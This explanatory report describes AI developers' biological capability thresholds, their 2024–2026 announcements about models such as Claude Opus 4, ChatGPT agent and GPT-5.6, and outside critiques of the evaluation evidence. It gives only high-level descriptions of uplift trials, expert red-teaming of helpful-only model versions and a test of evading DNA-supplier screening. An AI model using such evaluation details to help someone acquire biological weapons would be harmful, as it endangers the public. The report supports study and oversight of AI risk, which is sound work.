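# Outside scrutiny of AI developers' claims about biological risk levels

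## Biological capability thresholds and what it means to cross one

A biological capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer considers a model dangerous enough, if misused, to need stronger protections. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models, Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and OpenAI (the models behind ChatGPT), all publish safety policies that contain such thresholds. Since 2024 they have announced where their newest models stand relative to these thresholds. Outside experts disagree about how well the evidence supports those announcements. Some of the disagreement is about biology and testing, and some arises because the wording of the thresholds leaves much open to interpretation.

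Safety policies of this kind are recent and mostly voluntary. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a developer first tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve published examples. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) found that every policy published by July 2025 referred to biological risk. Anthropic said the risk gets this attention because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper laboratory supplies and services may have lowered practical obstacles that used to protect everyone by default. California and the European Union have since added legal duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how OpenAI plans to meet them.

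### Basic terms

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have, usually the internet. A model that only recites a textbook provides no uplift to someone who already has that textbook. To measure uplift, Anthropic asked two groups to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. Both groups had basic internet resources, and one also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the uplift was the difference between the two groups' grades.

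Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. Anthropic first applied a set of them, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the central safeguard, a group of separate language models called classifiers that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of harmful biological content as it appears. Other ASL-3 measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the other protections.

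A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safety decisions. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, contains the results of the capability tests Anthropic ran before release. In February 2026, Anthropic also began publishing risk reports. *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the company's current policy, covers all of its models and the safeguards around them, and new editions are due every three to six months.

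An infohazard is information that could help someone cause harm if published. In its account of ASL-3, Anthropic withheld the details of the threats it had prioritized, saying they might encourage attempts. That reason may well be sound, but readers still don't know the scenario against which the company judged its model.

### The thresholds in the developers' words

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold concerning novices and known agents, and an upper one concerning skilled people and new agents. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds differently. The table summarizes the definitions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and includes Anthropic's older threshold that led to ASL-3. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

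| Threshold | Whom the model would help | To do what | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (the ASL-3 trigger in 2025) | People with basic science or engineering backgrounds | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Apply the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections |
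| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and deploy novel weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Meet the "High" standard of security, and of misuse safeguards before outside release |
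| OpenAI, Critical | An expert; or nobody, where the model works without human intervention | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel one | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", by known or novel means | Approve a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) before outside release; secure the weights |

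CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3, but it drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds the condition about catastrophic potential. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and asks whether the model could "functionally substitute" for an expert whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. Anthropic (2026) introduced this wording when it revised the threshold in May 2026.

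OpenAI's High threshold depends on the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help that makes a difference to the outcome. One outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the definition could require 0.01% of novices to succeed, or all of them. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Anthropic's "significantly help". Neither phrase comes with a number, so two experts could disagree about whether the same trial result meets the definition.

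Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources rather than their training, so its threshold does not correspond exactly to the novice and expert categories used by the other two. The company runs what it calls early-warning evaluations and sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, so that a model triggers the alert before a later version can reach that level between two full assessments. Google DeepMind then assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, which usually means safeguards. If it judges the model still distant from that level, it may move the alert threshold instead. In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

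The definitions also differ in what they compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. As time passes, all of these baselines fall further behind the tools people actually have. A new model could therefore cross a threshold while adding very little to what people can already get from other models, so a critic who shows that it adds little has not shown that it falls below the threshold.

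Crossing a threshold also doesn't automatically trigger a fixed set of protections. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it announces the change, remains more protective than that developer and finds no meaningful increase in overall risk. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to promise to meet that standard alone.

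### Below, approaching, not ruled out, crossed

News reports tend to conflate four statements about a model and a threshold. The statements differ in what the developer has concluded and what evidence it would need.

A developer that places a model below a capability threshold is claiming that the model lacks the ability the threshold describes. Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, to be "sufficiently far below" CBRN-3 to release with ordinary protections. OpenAI placed its o3 model below its High threshold in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

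The same OpenAI post contains an example of "approaching" a threshold. The company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High. This was a forecast about products that did not yet exist, and it did not change o3's status, although a hurried reader could take it as a finding about the model then on sale.

"Cannot be ruled out" describes the limits of the developer's knowledge. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on Anthropic's tests, and some outside testers told the company that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had seen. Anthropic still had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it applied them as a precaution and kept the option of withdrawing them if further study showed the model to be below the threshold. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule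 this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

"Crossed" means there has been a positive finding that the model has the ability described in the threshold's definition. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, makes that finding after reviewing the test results and any other evidence it requested.

The last two statements can look the same to outsiders because both trigger the stronger safeguards. The switch to ASL-3 in May 2025 shows that Anthropic could no longer confidently say Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it does not show that the model could enable a science graduate to make a biological weapon.

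A developer can also reach different conclusions about the same model at different thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 protections against known weapons while judging that the model was "not yet at the level" of helping well-resourced actors with novel ones. Each conclusion also applies only to a particular field. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities concerned cyberattacks.

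### Rule-out evaluations

Developers often say "cannot be ruled out" because they mostly use rule-out evaluations. These test for an ability that a dangerous model would need but that would not make it dangerous by itself. For example, a test might consist of written questions about why a virology experiment went wrong. A model that cannot answer them could hardly talk a beginner through the same problem in a laboratory, so a low score is decent evidence that the model is below the threshold. A high score leaves it largely uncertain whether the model has crossed the threshold, because the beginner would also need materials, manual skill and persistence, which a written test does not measure.

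OpenAI itself says that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not prove it has. Its procedure accordingly starts with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that signals a possible crossing. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may stop there. Otherwise, the group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert probing of the model or laboratory studies.

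This method becomes inconclusive as models improve. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude had gone within a year from below the level of leading experts to comfortably above it on a virology troubleshooting test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Such a result removes one of the grounds for calling a model "below" and provides no other basis for classifying it. The developer is then in the middle category until somebody runs a harder kind of test. Even a harder test needs a theory of how an attack would unfold, and OpenAI concedes that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about this.

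A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless testers have tried hard to draw out what the model can do, an effort called elicitation. A model that refuses half the questions, or that works without tools an attacker would give it, will look weaker than it is. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, and it still regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability.

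### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

The basic difficulty with all these statements is that the same company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, chooses what to publish and sells the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both consult biosecurity specialists and give government institutes in the United States and Britain access for testing, but each company makes the decision itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the result. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework had improved but still relied on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

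Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI may redact or summarise its results to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic may redact for similar reasons, though it promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. It commits to outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for a review, so crossing a biological threshold is not enough.

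A developer has reasons to understate danger. OpenAI says that declaring a threshold crossed can mean delaying a release, restricting who can use the model or disabling features, "even if it disappoints users". Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic admits in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

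Developers also have reasons to overstate biological risk. The abilities that make a model dangerous in biology also make it useful to customers. OpenAI wrote that the reasoning which speeds up drug discovery could also help people recreate biological threats, so a warning about such threats implies that the model could help with drug discovery. The same post ends by describing safety and security as sectors that "will pencil out for investors". A company that adopts safeguards before it has to may also look more responsible than its competitors to customers and regulators. These incentives don't show that any particular announcement was exaggerated, but a cautious announcement may still serve the developer's interests.

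Whether developers have more reason to exaggerate or understate risk probably depends on the threshold. Safeguards at the lower level are a fairly light burden: Anthropic expected its classifiers to affect a narrow range of traffic and require a moderate amount of computing. Crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold would oblige the company to stop developing the model. If commercial motives distort these judgements at all, they probably lead developers to exaggerate risk mainly at the lower thresholds and understate it mainly where a crossing would stop the work.

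## What the developers have announced since 2024, and on what evidence

In late 2024, OpenAI still said that its models could help experts with biological threats but could not help beginners. By the summer of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would rule out that their models could seriously help beginners, and both still apply stronger safeguards to their newest models. The evidence for this change is mostly written tests and expert opinion. Claude Opus 4 deserves the closest look because Anthropic published both the results of a trial with human participants and the thresholds it had set for judging them.

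### OpenAI from o1 to deep research

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with human participants in January 2024. That September, it raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from low to medium with o1-preview, an early version of its first "reasoning" model. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company did so because o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack.

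The full o1 model kept the medium rating in the system card that OpenAI (2024) updated on 5 December. OpenAI wrote that o1 "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* quotes the company's explanation that the rating was not higher because such experts already know a great deal and non-experts could not use the models to create a threat.

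The denial mattered commercially because, under the rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, again gives a medium rating, this time for the model before safeguards.

OpenAI changed its position in February 2025, when it released deep research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes a report. The company announced that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, though it still placed them below its threshold.

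### Claude Opus 4: the decision and the tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, having decided to use them before the test results were in. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it resolved to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary, partly to be ready in time and partly to start learning from their use. That Anthropic activated ASL-3 is therefore weak evidence about the model's abilities. The tests bear on a narrower claim, that Anthropic could not rule out the danger.

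Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a short announcement that accompanied a longer report, says that stronger protections are required when a model reaches a threshold, or when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Under that wording, ASL-3 protections are compulsory if Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless described activating them as a precaution that its policy allowed.

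Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company reached its decision. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, examined several versions of the model from different points in training, including helpful-only versions, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards and refusal training. The team compiled all their scores into one report. A second internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then made the decision.

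Seven biological tests addressed the ASL-3 threshold. The table gives the line Anthropic set for each before judging the result.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of written weapons-acquisition plans | Uplift up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Red-teaming by biosecurity specialists | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some stages; critical errors remained |
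| Two long virology tasks done by the model alone | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above the line, as its predecessor already was |
| Knowledge questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading the screening done by DNA suppliers | A complete success for at least one pathogen | No complete success |
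| Four public question sets on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Claude Opus 4 clearly passed the threshold on the virology questions with images, but Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. On the weapons-knowledge questions, Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than two earlier Claude models, which had each beaten the experts on 18 questions. Anthropic put little trust in that comparison because people had graded the answers and their grading varied.

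The long virology tasks gave the most worrying result. The model scored 83% on one of them, above the threshold at which Anthropic had said a result would rule in ASL-3 abilities. Anthropic wrote only that the model's performance on the two tasks increased its level of concern. One reason for restraint is that the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came mainly from computer-based design work, and much less from the laboratory protocols that a beginner would have to carry out. Still, taken literally, the published thresholds put the model above the line on one test and below it on several others.

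### The weapons-acquisition trial

The trial tested whether the model helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic hired participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that recruit people for AI work, and placed eight to ten of them in each group. They had up to two days to draft a complete plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude, including its extended reasoning and research tools. Participants could use any software they liked, but Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use it. Deloitte, a consultancy with a biosecurity practice, graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps a real attempt would need.

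The control group averaged 25%, and the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. Anthropic divided the second figure by the first and reported an uplift of 2.53×. People using Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released the same day, averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70×. They used an early version that was probably weaker than the final one. In the previous round, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53× after Deloitte updated its grading.

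All three figures are below 2.8×, the level Anthropic had called acceptable. The company cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, whose result it judged "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". In effect, it applied a stricter standard than the published 2.8×, leaving room for error.

The trial was too small to show which side of the 2.8× line the model was on, so it supports "cannot rule out" but would not have supported "crossed". The measured uplift would have reached 2.8× if the group using Opus 4 had averaged 70% instead of 63%, or if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. Both shifts are well inside the margins Anthropic reported, and in groups this small, different work from one or two people could produce either of them. The true uplift could just as easily be well below the measured 2.53×.

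The thresholds themselves are less well supported. Anthropic attributed them to its "threat analysis" but did not publish the calculation. Outside critics have also questioned the use of a ratio, which could not have reached 5× here because a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control average.

Claude Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans, but every participant, with or without the model, made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic called trials of this kind "substantially weaker proxies" for real events, which depend on practical skill, materials and persistence as well as a written plan.

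### From the results to "not possible"

Deloitte also supplied the red-teamers, specialists who try to get dangerous help from a model. Over three days they held long conversations with the ordinary and helpful-only versions, then reported on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted substantially increased risk in certain steps toward a weapon, but also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

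The experts' judgement deserves weight because they can probe in conversation in ways that a fixed question set cannot. But it is less independent of the other results than it looks. Deloitte graded the acquisition trial, wrote the 33 knowledge questions and helped develop the long virology tasks. If the firm was mistaken about which steps are hardest for an attacker, that mistake could affect four of the seven tests.

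Anthropic's announcement, as reproduced by the reference site Longterm Wiki, opens by saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible for Claude Opus 4", as it had been for all of the model's predecessors. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations, and models had become too capable for some of them. Claude Opus 4 came close to the threshold in the acquisition trial and exceeded it on one long virology task, and the specialists reported more risk than before. Anthropic therefore had no firm basis for placing the model below the ASL-3 threshold, and it said that a conclusive assessment would need more detailed study.

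Readers of Anthropic's card can check that the tests failed to exclude the danger, but they cannot work out how likely Anthropic thought it was. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world, and how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. It said its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which the card does not set out. Anthropic also withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive, though it shared the full assessment with its outside testing partners.

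Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, sounded more alarmed in the press. He told TIME that a person could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His words are consistent with the official position, which also did not rule the risk out. But the quoted remarks omit the participants' critical failures and the tests on which the model fell short.

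Anthropic was much more confident in ruling out the next level, ASL-4, although it had gathered less evidence than for ASL-3. At the time, ASL-4 concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A single bioengineering expert questioned the model for two days and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a set of creative biology questions, the model scored 45%, against 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic had no pass mark for that test and did not treat the result as a strong reason to rule anything out. The model scored clearly below the lower line on four of six computational tasks. These results suggest that the model had gained little in the relevant skills, but they are weaker evidence of how far it was from the threshold, especially as Anthropic described its understanding of the ASL-4 threat as preliminary.

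### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

On 18 June 2025, in the first of two statements within a month, OpenAI forecast that its upcoming models would reach the High level. It presented no new test results, arguing instead that it would be unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. It also said it was investing in laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless substitute tasks.

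On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with the ability to operate a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat the launch as High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of that threshold.

OpenAI's stated reason was that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that while each recent improvement might look minor alone, enough of them together could carry a model across the threshold. This warning is sound, because a company that asked only whether each new model was much better than the last could pass any threshold without noticing. But the argument cannot be used to identify which model crosses the threshold, because it would have applied nearly as well to the model before ChatGPT agent and applies to every later one.

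The test results were mixed, and many resembled those of o3, which OpenAI had kept below High:

- On virology troubleshooting questions the agent scored no higher than earlier models. All of them beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low the year before.
- On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols it did better than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison, but stayed below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs.
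- On questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people normally pick up by doing the work, it beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%. It fell short of the 80% that experts reached when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question.

SecureBio, which had also supplied the virology questions, reported the strongest sign of new abilities. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of the agent and judged it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that reward finding and combining many sources. On those tasks, they considered some of its abilities qualitatively new and useful to an attacker. On ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed, so the comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent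 failed just as o3 had. An apparent change in the product during the assessment lowered the agent's scores on two other tests.

OpenAI separately invited seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement. They also found wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. OpenAI defines its High threshold by what a novice could do, and the people these specialists expected to gain most had more experience than that. The published evidence supports OpenAI's modest wording, but would not have supported an announcement that the model had crossed the threshold.

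In 2025, Google DeepMind similarly announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems, had triggered the company's early-warning alert for CBRN uplift. The other two developers' closest term for this is "approaching".

### The announcements of 2026

A year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still describing its High classification as a precaution. It announced in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, that it was treating all three models in a new family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High. This was the first time OpenAI had given the designation, in any field of risk, to the smaller and faster models of a family. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July.

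OpenAI's reasoning had become more formal. It assumes that the main obstacle for a novice is learning to work in a laboratory, and it uses four tests of that skill, each with an "indicative threshold" taken from experts' scores. The best results in the family passed three of them:

| Test of laboratory skill | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% |
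| Faulty published protocols, open-ended | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% |
| Faulty unpublished protocols, short answers | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Two of the three passes need qualification. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model. This is reasonable for ruling out danger, but the adjustment can decide the result. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% without it and 83.8% with it. OpenAI also suspected that this test and the one on unpublished protocols were saturated, since GPT-5.6 scored lower than its predecessor on both. The virology result is well above its threshold, but models had been beating the average expert on that material for more than a year.

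The company drew the suitably limited conclusion that the models should be "precautionarily treated as High", and said that further laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion". It had also considered red-teaming, external testing and earlier laboratory studies. After a year of new models and new tests, it still did not claim to have found that the models had crossed the threshold.

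For the Critical threshold, which concerns novel threats, OpenAI assumes that the main obstacle is designing a new pathogen. It used three biological design tests as proxies, and GPT-5.6 scored below the indicative threshold on each. On one of them, Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as its predecessor. OpenAI set these thresholds using expert guidance, including a survey of 20 specialists for two of the tests. Critical also covers a model that completes the whole production cycle without human help, which none of the three tests measures directly.

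OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) repeats both classifications for new versions of Sol and Luna, released on 6 August. Each again passed three of the four laboratory tests. This time OpenAI ran only two of the three design tests. Both results were below their thresholds, so under the company's majority rule the third could not have changed the outcome. Under the same rule, a model could pass one design test and still count as below Critical on this part of the evidence.

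Anthropic's 2026 announcements also say that a model has reached one threshold but not the next. The company treats Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. It took the same position in September on Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Because the lower-level safeguards are already in place, the claim that a model has not reached the higher threshold now matters most. If that claim were wrong, a dangerous model would have too little protection, whereas wrongly placing a model at CB-1 or High would only restrict it more than necessary.

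### The announcements in order

| Date | Model | Statement | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Medium: can help experts plan to reproduce a known threat | Developer's evaluations |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | Models close to helping novices | Developer's evaluations |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 risks cannot be clearly ruled out | Small trial of written plans; expert red-teaming; tests of the model |
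| 18 June 2025 | Upcoming OpenAI models | Expected to reach High | Forecast without new results |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Tests of the model; SecureBio's assessment; expert ratings |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning alert for CBRN uplift | Developer's early-warning evaluations |
| 26 June and 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High, not Critical | Four laboratory-skill tests; three design tests; red-teaming, external testing and earlier laboratory studies |
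| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Developer's risk assessment |
| 6 August 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Treated as High, not Critical | Four laboratory-skill tests; two design tests |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Developer's risk assessment |

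## Judgements by outsiders who read the published reports

Anyone can compare a developer's conclusion with the results in its system card, without access to the model. Outside readers have done this with the biology sections since late 2024. They have objected more to reassurances than to warnings, and more to missing explanations than to wrong numbers.

### OpenAI's claim that o1-preview could not help beginners

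In its *o1 system card* of September 2024, OpenAI explained why it had rated o1-preview's risk no higher than medium. It said the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". Luca Righetti, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for the evidence for this claim and published his findings as *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*.

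OpenAI was developing a practical laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before finishing the test and shared no early results. It relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti argued that a multiple-choice test supports the claim only if it is clearly easier than helping a beginner in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it. He thought none of the three met both conditions.

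| Test | Clearly easier than helping a beginner? | o1-preview | Human experts | Clear failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (faulty laboratory protocols) | Yes | 81% | About 79%, with Google | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Plausibly, but OpenAI gave no sample questions | 69.1% | Not reported | Impossible to tell |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA experiments) | No | 39.4% | 60% | Below experts, but perhaps only in this set-up |

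ProtocolQA has 108 questions about laboratory procedures into which its designers had put errors or gaps. Righetti accepted that real laboratory work is harder, so a poor score would have been solid evidence for OpenAI. But a near-final version of o1-preview scored about 74%, and the final version scored 81%. OpenAI did not mention how people do on the test, though FutureHouse, which built it, had reported about 79% for experts who could search the web.

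The tacit-knowledge questions, which OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. OpenAI reported that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, with 69.1% against 66.7%. Righetti called the difference pretty trivial, and the version of o1-preview with safety training got the same score as GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no expert score for this test either. Righetti suspected that 69% might already be expert level, because difficult question sets often contain mistakes. In MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. The expert scores that OpenAI released with ChatGPT agent in 2025 support his suspicion, since an expert at the 80th percentile got 63% on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. If the questions had not changed much since 2024, o1-preview had already outscored most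 experts on a test that OpenAI cited as evidence of the model's limits.

Cloning Scenarios was the only test on which o1-preview clearly trailed the experts. Righetti doubted that this gap meant much for beginners. FutureHouse had designed the test to find out whether models can assist professional biologists, who need special software and 10 to 60 minutes per question. A model could fail it and still be a useful laboratory coach. He also thought that o1-preview might do better with the right software, or with a person breaking the problem into steps. The evidence that software would help was poor, since the US AI Safety Institute had given models DNA software and found no clear effect on this test. There was better evidence for working with a person. On an earlier set of long biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o seemed to score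 close to zero by itself. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading between the novices' results and GPT-4o's own.

He also noticed that four of the five model versions in OpenAI's chart had scored 39.4% on Cloning Scenarios, and he wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. The small number of questions could also explain the matching scores. OpenAI used 33, so 39.4% is 13 correct answers, and the fifth version had 12. A test on which GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview all score within one question of each other is not much use for detecting progress.

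Another part of the card is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reassurance. The company asked 44 biology experts to compare answers by models with answers by human experts. When judging which answer would be easier to carry out in a laboratory, they preferred the one from o1-preview without safety training 74% of the time. They judged only the text, since nobody carried out the procedures, but the text offered the sort of help that OpenAI said the model could not give.

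Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he did not know whether OpenAI could tell. He was criticizing the argument, and OpenAI may still have been right about the model. Better multiple-choice tests might not have settled the matter. In the discussion under his post, the biologist behind BioLP-bench, another protocol test, pointed out that GPT-4o and an older Claude model had scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, which is supposed to measure much the same skill.

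### Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) compares what eight developers had published about their biological evaluations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published it three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta mentioned testing Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any such testing.

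Many of these evaluations were benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages come from small counts (OpenAI's is two out of four), so they describe each company's approach only roughly, but they do show how much of the public case consisted of benchmarks.

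Three benchmarks turned up most often, and Ho and Berg did not think equally well of them:

- The Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot virology experiments and targets practical knowledge that is hard to find online. They considered it by far the most informative.
- LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, covers general laboratory biology. They were unsure that errors planted in a public protocol resemble real ones, and an attacker could simply look up the correct version.
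- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge in a style they compared to a science quiz.

LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated by then. The outside reviewers thought Anthropic had probably made a mistake in calling the virology test saturated too, because the best result by any model was only 43.8%, even though Claude Opus 4 had beaten the average expert. The two sides seem to mean different things by "saturated". Anthropic was concerned that once a model beats the experts, the test can no longer show that it lacks their knowledge. But a developer that drops the test too early loses a way to tell whether its next model is better.

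Ho and Berg could say very little about the other evaluations because the developers had described them only briefly. They accepted that some details would be dangerous to publish, but did not think this fully explained the omissions, because the cards also left out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial of weapons-acquisition plans.

### A fivefold threshold on a baseline of 25%

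In that trial, uplift was the average score of the group with the model divided by the average score of the group without it. The group without the model averaged 25%, so reaching Anthropic's upper threshold of fivefold uplift would have required the other group to average 125%. If scores are capped at 100%, uplift could not have exceeded fourfold, even if every plan had been perfect.

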